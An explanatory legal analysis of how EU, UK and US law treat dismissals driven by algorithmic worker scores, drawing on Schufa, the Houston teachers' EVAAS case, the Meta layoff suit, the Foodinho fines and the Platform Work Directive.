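The CJEU first observed that the GDPR doesn't define "decision". It considered the word broad enough to include the result of a calculation, since it covers any act that significantly affects someone. Schufa's scoring met the second condition because it is *profiling*, meaning automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics, and no human takes part in producing the score. The third condition depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that a score counts as a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

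The court also argued that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. People subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If Schufa hadn't made a decision, it wouldn't owe OQ this information. The bank might owe it to her, but generally couldn't provide it, because it doesn't know how Schufa calculates its scores. By treating the score as a decision, the court made Schufa responsible for providing the information.

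### Whether the ruling covers employees' scores

Much of the Schufa ruling seems to apply to employment. A job is a contractual relationship, which dismissal terminates, and the GDPR lists performance at work among the things that profiling evaluates. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that regulators have indicated the ruling may affect other industries.

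The argument about a gap in protection carries over less well to an employer that scores its own workers. The same company holds the formula and dismisses people, so a worker who wants an explanation knows whom to ask. The CJEU tied its reasoning to cases with three parties. If the warehouse calculates its own scores and a manager dismisses the worker who scored 82, a court could examine the dismissal directly, as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber, without having to treat the score as a separate decision.

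If a vendor calculates the score, three parties are again involved. But the Wiesbaden court's question concerned one *controller*, a company that determines why and how to process the data, sending a score to another. Schufa is a controller because it runs its scoring as its own business. Many software vendors process data on the employer's instructions, which makes them *processors* under the law. In that case the employer remains responsible for explaining the score, and can't refuse on the grounds that the vendor keeps the formula secret. The closest workplace parallel to Schufa would be a firm that compiles its own risk scores on workers and sells them to many employers.

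How strongly an employer draws on a score is also harder to determine. The CJEU had a finding that low scores almost always led to refusal, so it didn't have to say what lower rate would suffice. If 100 warehouse workers score below 85 and managers dismiss 97 of them, the case closely resembles Schufa. If they dismiss 30, the score has some influence, but it seems wrong to say it decided those cases when 70 people with similar scores kept their jobs.

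The hardest case is a diligent manager who usually agrees with the software. Suppose she spends an hour on each file and hears the worker's explanation, but still dismisses 97 out of every 100 workers the software flags. She would probably satisfy the Amsterdam appeal judges, who looked at the quality of the human review. In *Schufa*, however, the CJEU looked at how much weight the score carried, and a 97% rate suggests that it carried a lot. The best way to reconcile the two is to ask whether she would have reached the same conclusions from the scanner log and the conversation without seeing the score. If so, she agrees with the score but doesn't draw strongly on it. That is hard to prove afterwards, especially given automation bias.

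### Decisions made in stages

Two years before the ruling, *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identified the problem of where to locate a decision in a process with several stages. The article sets out five difficulties with Article 22, all of which can arise in the warehouse.

An employer might have a manager review some workers' cases and not others. It could send scores between 75 and 84 to the manager and let software dismiss everyone below 75. An auditor who found that a person had reviewed 90% of the cases might call the process human on the whole, even though it was fully automatic for a worker who scored 71. Article 22 gives the right to each individual, so the average shouldn't matter. Binns and Veale warn that such selective automation could go unnoticed.

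It is also unclear whether the decision is the calculation of the 82, the drafting of the letter or the manager's signature. *Schufa* partly answers this, since an earlier step can count as the decision if later ones depend heavily on it. Lölfing and Boardman state this point in the title of their commentary for the law firm Bird & Bird, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

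It is also unclear whether a decision must actually affect a worker for Article 22 to apply. The software scores every worker every week, and most score above 85 and notice nothing. If a decision is significant only when it does harm, the employer learns which scores the article covered only after acting on them. If a potential effect is enough, the article covers every weekly score. The second reading gives workers more protection, because the employer would have to prepare safeguards in advance, but it also applies the same rule to many trivial calculations.

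An early automatic step can also limit what a person can do later. Suppose workers can appeal to a panel of colleagues, but software first rejects any appeal without a document attached. However carefully the panel considers the cases it sees, it can't help workers whose appeals it never receives, and its members may not know that such workers exist.

Finally, focusing on the last step can draw attention away from the earlier ones. A court that asks only whether the manager read the file might never ask why the cutoff was set at 85, or whether the scanners work properly in the cold store. The manager can't fix either problem by reading the file more carefully.

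### Explanations and trade secrets

The CJEU returned to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency resisted telling her how it had reached that result.

The court held that she was entitled to a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough. The judges suggested that the agency could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest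 in secrecy in each case. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

For the warehouse worker, an explanation of this kind might be that two long gaps on Tuesday lowered her score by five points, and that she would have scored 87 without them. This is much more useful to her than the formula, because if a broken scanner caused the gaps, she can say so and her manager has something specific to check. It also answers the question of causation, because it identifies the data without which she would have kept her job.

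However, this right belongs only to people subject to automated decisions within Article 22. A worker whose manager carried out a real review can still ask for her personal data, but may not be able to demand the logic behind the score that prompted the review. Employers that add a conscientious reviewer could therefore owe less explanation than employers that don't, which is odd because the reviewer may not understand the score.

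### Changes in Britain and a proposal in the EU

Britain has moved away from a general prohibition. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

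The ICO wrote its lateness example for the old law, but the reasoning also fits the new wording. In that guidance, the ICO requires active review by someone with discretion to change the result and says a "token gesture" is not enough. Under either version of the law, the employer has to show that the manager could have decided not to issue the warning.

The larger change is that an employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health information or union membership. The employer must tell the worker about the decision, let her respond, and give her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Data protection law therefore now allows a British employer to dismiss a worker first and review the decision afterwards. Unfair dismissal law is separate and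 may still make that costly.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower change as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of the circumstances in which companies may make solely automated decisions. The list contains the same three exceptions, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. An employer that claims automation is necessary would no longer have to explain why a manager couldn't make the decision. Platform workers would still have separate protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive. For now, the original Article 22 remains in force in the EU.

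### The five arrangements under Article 22

The table applies the EU test to the warehouse worker whose score of 82 leads to her dismissal, assuming no exception covers the employer.

| Arrangement | Does Article 22 prohibit the dismissal? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A. Dashboard | Usually not | Whether the manager may ignore the score |
| B. Flag | Possibly | What the manager finds out after the flag |
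| C. Letter awaiting a signature | Possibly | Whether the manager examines the case before signing |
| D. Letter sent after 24 hours | Yes, if nobody opened the file | Whether the employer can prove that someone did |
| E. Letter sent at once | Yes | A later review doesn't change the answer |

By Uber's description, its fraud system belonged under B, because the software raised a signal without proposing any action and two people had to agree before anyone lost an account. That is more human involvement than C requires, but Uber still lost on appeal. An employer therefore can't ensure that a decision doesn't count as automated just by choosing an arrangement that includes a person.

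Arrangement A can also fail if the staff handbook obliges managers to dismiss anyone who spends three weeks below 85. Under the regulators' guidelines, a person who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result doesn't count as involved.

Under D, the answer may differ between two workers with identical letters. If the manager has time for 30 of 100 files and examines those properly, the 30 dismissals he allows are probably human decisions, and the other 70 are solely automated. This is the selective automation that Binns and Veale describe. The employer would need records of which files he opened and what he did with them.

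Nobody at Ibrahim Diallo's company intended to dismiss him, which would make his an unusual case under E. But the CJEU's broad reading of "decision" doesn't require anyone to intend the result, and an automatic process had ended his access to work on the basis of a record about him. If he had worked in Berlin instead of Los Angeles, he would have had a good argument that his employer had broken the law.

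## Scores used to choose whom to dismiss: Houston's teachers and Meta's layoffs

American federal law has no counterpart to Article 22, so workers who object to a score have to show that their employer broke some other law. Teachers in Houston relied on the constitutional right to due process. Twenty-six workers at Meta are relying on laws that protect people who take leave or have a disability. Both employers say that people chose whom to dismiss, and the dispute is about how far a score had already determined their choice.

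### How Houston scored its teachers

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began to judge teachers partly on their students' test results. Raw results would have penalised anyone who taught weaker students, so the district used a *value-added* model, which is meant to isolate what a teacher contributed to students' progress. The software company SAS owned this model, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), and calculated the scores.

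The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlines how SAS scored teachers. SAS compared the average growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average for the same grade or course. If students across Texas gained 10 points in fifth-grade mathematics and one teacher's students gained 7, her raw score would be −3. A class can do badly by chance, so SAS divided the raw score by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone might move it. With a standard error of 1.5, her index would be −2.

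The index put each teacher in one of five bands, from "well above" (2 or more) to "well below" (less than −2). This teacher would be "below" at −2.00 but "well below" at −2.01. Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

Because the shortfall is divided by the standard error, the band depends on how certain the estimate is as well as how far the students fell short. If the teacher had a small class and a standard error of 3, the same three-point shortfall would give her an index of −1, which counted as "no detectable difference". A colleague with more students, a standard error of 1 and the same shortfall would get −3 and be placed in the bottom band.

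Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014, and 30% in 2014–15. The rest covered how she taught and whether she met professional expectations. On paper, this gave the district some *corroboration*, a check of the score against other evidence before the district acted on it. A supervisor who had seen her teach well could offset a bad score.

The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors match their ratings of teaching to EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the allegation is true, the supervisors' ratings did very little to corroborate the EVAAS scores. A supervisor who would have rated a teacher's lessons 4 out of 5 might have given them a 2 after seeing her low EVAAS score. Anyone reading the file later would think that two independent assessments agreed,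 when the supervisor had based one on the other.

### How the district used the ratings

In 2012 the district made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their value-added scores. It evaluated principals and other administrators on whether the district met this goal.

The district fell far short. Over the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of the teachers rated ineffective left.

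It is unclear how many teachers lost their jobs because of a score. *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) puts the number at 221 in a single year, but Ravitch is a critic of the method, and the court's opinion does not contain that figure and describes fewer cases. The union's president identified 12 members whose contracts he said the district had terminated for low scores, though all of them resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings. Four teachers were told by letter that the school board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them because of poor student progress, value-added scores or both. The district also approved severance packages for dozens more whom it had proposed to dismiss over performance and students' lack of progress.

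A teacher who resigns once she knows she will be dismissed never gets a hearing, so nobody has to weigh her score against her explanation, and her departure may look voluntary in the district's records. The judge didn't let the district rely on such resignations. He cited an earlier case in which an employee forced to choose between resigning and being fired could still bring a due-process claim.

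The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone *solely* because of a low score. The judge, Stephen Smith, thought the record indicated otherwise.

### A score that nobody could check

Houston teachers had far better formal protection than Uber drivers. Under Texas law, a teacher could bring a representative to a hearing, question the witnesses against her, present her own evidence and address the board before its final ruling. This is close to a duty to decide, because she kept her job until people had heard her side.

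But she had no way to contest the score itself. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district didn't audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score from the information available to her. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher had.

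The score might be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a mistyped test result or a bug in the software. The district acknowledged this, but told teachers in an FAQ that it couldn't recalculate one person's result because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay again, and the new run might change all the other teachers' reports.

A simplified example with four teachers shows how correcting one teacher's data can change every teacher's score. Their students gained 6, 9, 11 and 14 points, an average of 10, so the teachers score −4, −1, +1 and +4. If the 14 is corrected to 10, the average falls to 9 and the scores become −3, 0, +2 and +1. The second teacher has gone from below average to average, though only the fourth teacher's data was corrected. In a statewide system, one correction would usually change the other scores only slightly. However,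 Houston sorted teachers into bands using scores calculated to two decimal places, so a slight change could move someone into a lower band.

Smith called this a "house-of-cards fragility". It also meant that a teacher would have needed the data behind every teacher's score, not just her own students' results, to verify her own.

Smith relied mainly on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use. The only evidence against them was laboratory tests that had found traces of cocaine in their urine, and the samples had since been destroyed. The controllers could question the laboratory's director about his methods, but the appeal court held that this wasn't enough, because they couldn't have the samples tested themselves. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because researchers still argued about whether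 value-added models measure good teaching, whereas a second laboratory can check a urine sample by a method everyone accepts.

The district replied that due process couldn't oblige SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said that in that case the district had to give up its policy of using the secret scores to dismiss teachers.

The district also argued that the score was only "one factor" that a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. He inferred this from the district's policies and didn't describe any hearing where an officer had deferred to a score. The exit figures are some evidence against his inference, because most low-rated teachers stayed. But we don't know who decided to keep them, and if principals did so before a case reached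 a hearing, the figures aren't evidence of how free the hearing officers were.

### What the Houston ruling settled

The district had asked for summary judgment, which means winning without a trial because the other side's evidence can't support its claim. In May 2017, Smith refused the request for the claim about unfair procedure, so that claim could go to trial.

The district won on everything else. The teachers had argued that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way to judge them, but the constitutional test is very lenient and allows governments to use imprecise measures. Rothstein himself had accepted that good evidence linked EVAAS scores to teachers' effect on test results. The court therefore never held that the scores were inaccurate. Its objection would apply even to a quite accurate model, because a teacher whom the model scored wrongly would have no way to show the error.

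The two sides settled that October. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the ban applies for as long as a teacher can't independently test or challenge her score. The district also agreed to set up a panel of district and teacher representatives to advise on appraisals. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

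So the settlement leaves room for value-added scores if a vendor is willing to disclose enough. The union's president said that the district had no such vendor. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts what the state may do, so the constitutional argument is also limited to public employers, and Meta's workers can't use it.

### What the 26 Meta workers allege

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and it began the layoffs on 20 May. Twenty-six of the people it had selected sued on 13 July in federal court in northern California, under the names Doe 1 to Doe 26. They say each had taken protected leave or sought a disability accommodation. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, eight are women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four are men who had taken parental leave.

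Their central allegation, which HR Grapevine (2026) quoted, is that the list didn't come from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". They say that Meta scored and ranked people with a collection of internal AI systems. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, and CBS News listed the alleged inputs:

- performance ratings and rankings that Meta produced with the help of algorithms;
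- activity data from company devices, including keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content, browser history and messages;
- counts of AI tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which roughly measure how much someone uses AI tools;
- Metamate, an internal AI assistant, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own documents and communications.

The workers say that many of the resulting scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on leave. For example, a person recovering from surgery types nothing and uses no tokens. The complaint, as quoted in Human Resources Director's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, says that Meta did not adjust the inputs for leave or pause the system for an individual review.

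The workers also claim that the process fell more heavily on women, because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. This is a *disparate impact* claim, which challenges a rule that looks neutral but burdens a protected group more than others without being necessary for the job. Such a claim doesn't require the employer to have intended the effect. It also doesn't require software to have made the decision, since a manager could apply the same rule by hand.

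The workers' stories fit the theory about missing output to different degrees. In Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*, an engineer says his ratings fell after he took leave for an injury, as the theory would predict. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta accused of using AI to pick employees with medical conditions* describes a manager with high reviews who gave notice in April that she would take maternity leave, and learned weeks later that she was losing her job. Her future leave couldn't have lowered her output, so either her earlier leaves counted against her or something else explains her selection. Another worker says his manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected. The manager may have known how the scoring worked, or managers may have held leave against people, in which case the layoffs could be unlawful even if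 AI played no part.

### Scoring a worker who was away for 13 weeks

The arithmetic behind the complaint would work the same way in a spreadsheet. In a hypothetical example covering 26 weeks, one of two colleagues is on leave for half the time.

| | Worker who took leave | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks worked | 13 | 26 |
| Tasks per week worked | 12 | 10 |
| Total tasks | 156 | 260 |

The worker who took leave is 40% behind her colleague in total output but 20% ahead in output per week worked. If the employer has to lay off one of the two and ranks them by total output, she loses her job because of her leave, even though nobody entered "leave" as a criterion. *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*, a commentary by the law firm Holland & Hart, says that the lawsuit has proved nothing yet but urges employers to ask what their "neutral" metrics measure.

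Dividing by weeks worked mostly fixes the problem for a steady task count, but it works less well for AI tokens, because people's use of AI tools can grow quickly. Suppose everyone in the office uses 1 million tokens a week for the first 13 weeks and 3 million a week for the next 13, after the company tells them to use AI more. Someone who worked all 26 weeks averages 2 million. A worker who went on leave after week 13 averages 1 million, half her colleagues' score, although she used as many tokens as they did in every week she worked. To treat her fairly, the employer would have to compare her with her colleagues over the same 13 weeks.

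Neither method helps a worker whose disability slows her down while she is at work. If her condition limits her to 8 tasks a week, she scores 8 per week worked. No formula can determine from that score whether a reasonable accommodation would have raised it, which is one reason disability law calls for employers to assess people individually.

### Meta's answer and the rulings so far

Meta denies nearly all of this. Its spokesperson said that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". In court it submitted a declaration from Linh Doan, a director in its human resources department. According to Sellers, Doan listed the criteria as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She said that business leaders applied them, AI made none of the selections, and nobody was chosen because of leave or disability.

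The workers had signed agreements to take employment disputes to private arbitration and had already begun that process. They asked the court only to preserve their jobs in the meantime. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to issue an emergency order, and Meta could begin ending their employment on 22 July.

Orrick did find "serious questions going to the merits" of the claims. That phrase comes from the legal test for such orders and sets a lower bar than showing that the workers will probably win, which Orrick held they hadn't shown. Some coverage treated the finding as a warning to Meta, and the workers' lawyers stressed it too. Each side had given a sharply different account under oath, and nobody had yet tested Meta's. The workers couldn't supply direct evidence that AI chose them, since they "were not in the rooms where it happened", according to the order as quoted by Black (2026)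 in *Wave of the Future*. Orrick added that arbitration would have to include an exchange of evidence to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

Orrick denied the emergency order mainly because he found that an arbitrator could later compensate the workers for most of what they stood to lose, including pay, health insurance and shares. He was less sure about four workers on visas sponsored by Meta, who might have only 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes him as saying that this harm was "more than mere 'speculation'". He ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four.

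The workers then sought a longer-lasting injunction. Meta opposed it on 10 August, arguing that the workers could get everything they wanted in arbitration and that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the workers were unlikely to get the injunction. The evidence so far hadn't persuaded him that they would probably succeed, according to Miller's *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (2026). Orrick suggested that they pursue their request for an independent audit in arbitration.

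The judge has so far found the workers' evidence too thin for an injunction, but he hasn't found that Meta's account is true. The public may never learn which side was right. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer whom Black interviewed, expects arbitrators to decide the claims confidentially and set little precedent.

### Evidence that a score decided the outcome

Meta's statement and the workers' main allegation could both be true. Doan's list includes past performance ratings, which the workers allege AI tools helped to produce. For example, a director at some company could see a rating of 2 out of 5 beside an employee's name in a spreadsheet and add her to the layoff list. He would have used no AI and applied a neutral criterion, but if she was rated 2 only because she spent 13 weeks on leave, she would still have lost her job because of the leave.

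What this director could see therefore matters as much as whether he made the choice himself. An arbitrator would want to know whether the spreadsheet showed how each rating was calculated, and whether anyone had corrected the ratings for leave. The answers could also help Meta, because the theory about missing output would be hard to support if managers wrote the ratings themselves, without activity or token data, and judged people only on the weeks they had worked.

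Lists made before and after a manager sees the scores can show whether she agreed with them or followed them. Suppose she must cut 10 people out of 100. Before seeing any scores she lists ten names, six of which are among the ten lowest scorers. After seeing the scores she revises her list, and nine of the names are now among the lowest ten. The scores probably added three people, since the other six were already on her list. If she had seen the scores first, an auditor would find nine matches but couldn't tell how many of those people she would have chosen without the scores. Dated drafts of Meta's lists would therefore be better evidence of how much the scores mattered than anyone's recollection.

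An override rate, the share of cases in which people depart from the software's output, is easier to obtain but harder to interpret. In Houston, at least three-quarters of the teachers rated ineffective stayed each year, which is far from the "almost all cases" in *Schufa*. That figure alone doesn't show whether the district drew strongly on the scores, because we would also need to know how many *other* teachers left, which the opinion doesn't say. If 5% of them left, a teacher rated ineffective was about five times as likely to leave, but if 22% did, the rating made hardly any difference.

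The district's cutoff would have allowed a better test. Teachers at −1.99 and −2.01 have nearly the same measured performance, so a sharp difference in how many of them lose their jobs would probably come from the rating itself. If 4 out of 100 teachers just above the cutoff left, compared with 24 out of 100 just below it, the rating would account for about 20 of the 24 departures. This kind of evidence can show that a policy causes job losses, but it can't identify which 20 teachers left because of the rating, so an individual teacher would still have to show that she was one of them.

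The number of people suing Meta doesn't show that the layoffs fell disproportionately on people who had taken leave. If 5% of its staff had taken leave, a random choice of 8,000 people would have included about 400 of them, so 26 plaintiffs is unsurprising. The workers need to compare the share of leave-takers among everyone Meta laid off with their share among the staff it considered for layoff. A much higher share among those laid off would support the disparate impact claim, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was software, biased managers, or cuts that happened to fall on teams where many people had taken leave.

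The most direct way to test whether a worker's score led to her dismissal is to correct it for her leave and run the selection again. If her name drops off the list, the uncorrected score made the difference. An independent auditor could do this quickly if Meta had ranked people by a formula. But if leaders used their own judgment to weigh several criteria, as Meta's account suggests, the auditor would have to ask the same leaders to reconsider her case with the corrected rating. By then they would know that she was suing and that the company had told a court their first decision was sound.

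## Delivery riders and the EU rule that a human must dismiss

A delivery app can take away most of a rider's work without closing her account, because its software controls who rides when. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of Spain's Glovo, gave each rider an "excellence" score and used it to hand out delivery slots, usually an hour long. A separate algorithm, Jarvis, assigned the orders, as Inside Privacy's *Italian supervisory authority fines Foodinho over its use of performance management algorithms* explains.

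The score had five parts. *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, gives their weights. The table applies them to two hypothetical riders, with invented marks out of 100 for each part.

| Part of the score | Weight | Rider who can't work evenings | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 90 | 60 |
| Ratings from partner businesses | 5% | 90 | 60 |
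| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 0 | 100 |
| Orders delivered | 10% | 100 | 90 |
| Productivity on the platform | 35% | 80 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **56** | **77** |

The first rider does better on every part except high-demand hours and still finishes 21 points behind. Riders earned points for high-demand hours only if they chose at least five such shifts in seven consecutive days, so someone who chose four apparently got none. A low score then made it harder to get slots, so her income could fall without anyone at Foodinho deciding to cut it.

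### Two fines and a message to a dead man

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021). Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021) reported that Foodinho had 19,000 riders in Italy at the time and that the authority ordered it to change its algorithms. GRC World Forums reported that Foodinho had no procedure for riders to reach a person, give their side or contest a decision that excluded them from work. The authority also told Foodinho to check the accuracy of its data, because an error could cause a rider to lose deliveries or be removed from the platform.

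Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho s.r.l* lists Article 22(3) of the GDPR among the breaches. That paragraph sets out the safeguards a company must give people when an exception allows it to automate a decision. On this point, the authority faulted Foodinho for giving riders no recourse against automated decisions, not for automating them.

In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, who delivered for Glovo, died after a road accident in Florence. The company then sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for failing to comply with its terms and conditions. The deactivation led the Italian data protection authority to open a second investigation, which ended with Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) and a €5 million fine.

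As with Ibrahim Diallo's lockout, probably no one intended this result. A person who had to decide whether to close Galassi's account would at least have had a reason to ask why he had stopped working.

By the time of the second decision, Foodinho was calculating the excellence score from four parameters over 28 days, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024). Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records that the authority told the company to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback. The authority later extended the main compliance deadline from 60 days to 150, according to Centro Diritti Umani. Three years after the first order, it had again found Foodinho in breach of the safeguards in Article 22(3), according to Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl*.

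### What the Platform Work Directive requires

Two days before the second Foodinho decision, the EU published *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, which regulates who can decide to dismiss a worker. It covers companies that organise people's work through an app or website and use automated systems to do it. Most of its provisions on algorithms also protect self-employed riders, which matters because platforms usually treat riders as freelancers.

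Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which automated systems affect them. It must also state the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds on which it restricts or closes accounts. Under this rule, a Foodinho rider would have learned before her first delivery that high-demand hours made up 35% of her score.

Article 10, on human oversight, requires the platform to evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work through it. It must do this at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. It needs enough staff for the task, with the competence, training and authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this job, which gives some protection to a reviewer who overrides the system more often than her employer would like.

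Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment", "shall be taken by a human being". A platform therefore cannot let software close accounts while staff monitor the results, which the duties above would allow on their own. Unlike the GDPR, Article 10(5) has no exceptions for contract, consent or national law.

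The directive requires competence and authority of the people who oversee and evaluate the systems, but Article 10(5) doesn't repeat these requirements for the person who closes an account. A platform might therefore argue that any employee can make that decision. Courts would probably resist this argument, because the directive builds on the GDPR, under which the Amsterdam appeal court had already found Uber's human review to be merely symbolic.

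Once someone has made the decision, Article 11 gives workers the right to ask for an explanation and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence and authority. If the platform restricts or closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, compensate the worker.

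Platform workers have a right to an explanation of decisions "taken or supported" by an automated system. They keep this right even when a person carries out a real review, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR they might lose it. A rider whose manager spent an hour reviewing her file can still ask what part the software played.

### Deciding first or objecting afterwards

Suppose the software flags a rider for fraud. If the platform could rely on the GDPR's contract exception, it could suspend her the same day. She could ask for a person to review the case, but the GDPR generally gives companies a month to answer such requests, and she might earn nothing from the app in the meantime.

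Under the directive, she keeps working until a person decides otherwise. Suppose someone examines the flag and suspends her on 3 March. The platform must give her written reasons by that day, and if she requests a review on 5 March, it has until 19 March to reply. If the person examining the flag instead notices that the fraud signal was a mistake, she isn't suspended and doesn't need a review.

The deadlines for the review are not quite consistent. Article 11 requires the platform to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which in this example means by 17 March, two days before its reply is due. National laws may have to specify which date counts.

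A right to object helps only the riders who use it. If the software wrongly suspends 100 riders and 20 ask for a review, even a perfect reviewer leaves 80 mistakes in place. A person who has to decide all 100 cases could catch every mistake, but only by examining each case.

### How the rule treats C, D and E

Arrangement E, in which the software closes the account and a manager finds out later, breaks Article 10(5) even if the manager corrects mistakes quickly. The rule covers suspensions of any length, so Uber's defence that its automatic fraud suspensions were usually brief would fail.

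Under D, the account closes after 24 hours unless the manager objects. If he never opens the file, no human has made the decision. If he reads it and deliberately lets the timer run out, he has arguably made the decision, but the platform would struggle to prove it. Requiring him to click "close account" would be safer for the platform and would take almost no effort.

A dismissal signed by a manager is lawful if the signature expresses a decision, but a manager could sign 100 dismissal letters without reading any of them. The EU directive sets no minimum for how much the manager must review, so national laws and the courts will have to provide the rule against rubber-stamping.

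The directive is less clear about which decisions require a person. Its preamble treats any limit on someone's ability to work through the account as a restriction, including limited access to work assignments. Read literally, this would cover the rider who scored 56 and got no Friday slots, and a person would have to approve every allocation that left someone worse off. The lawmakers almost certainly didn't mean that, since elsewhere the directive regulates automatic allocation of work without banning it. More plausibly, a person must decide once a low score shuts a rider out of most of her work, but the directive sets no numerical threshold.

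Article 11 mentions refusing to pay for a delivery, but Article 10(5) does not. This directive would therefore still allow software to make a deduction like the one in the Ola case, unless the amount was large enough to be of equivalent detriment. The driver would be entitled to written reasons and a review.

### Four countries by the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

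Lithuania's parliament passed its law by 93 votes to 3, but authorities there won't issue fines until 2028, TV3's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams* reports. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found in late November that eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments. Until Germany passes its law, a rider in Berlin generally can't rely on Article 10(5) against a private platform and has to use Article 22 of the GDPR instead. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

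Once national laws are in place, data protection authorities will enforce the rules on algorithms, with fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Courts will also be able to order platforms to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. This power would have helped the Uber drivers, who lost their first case partly because they couldn't contradict what Uber said about its reviewers.

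### Employees outside the platforms

The directive does not protect the warehouse worker who scored 82, because she works for an ordinary employer rather than a platform. She depends on the GDPR and her country's dismissal law, even if her employer uses the same software as a platform. Many workers are in her position. In an October survey of small and medium-sized EU companies, 42% said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses, according to Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*.

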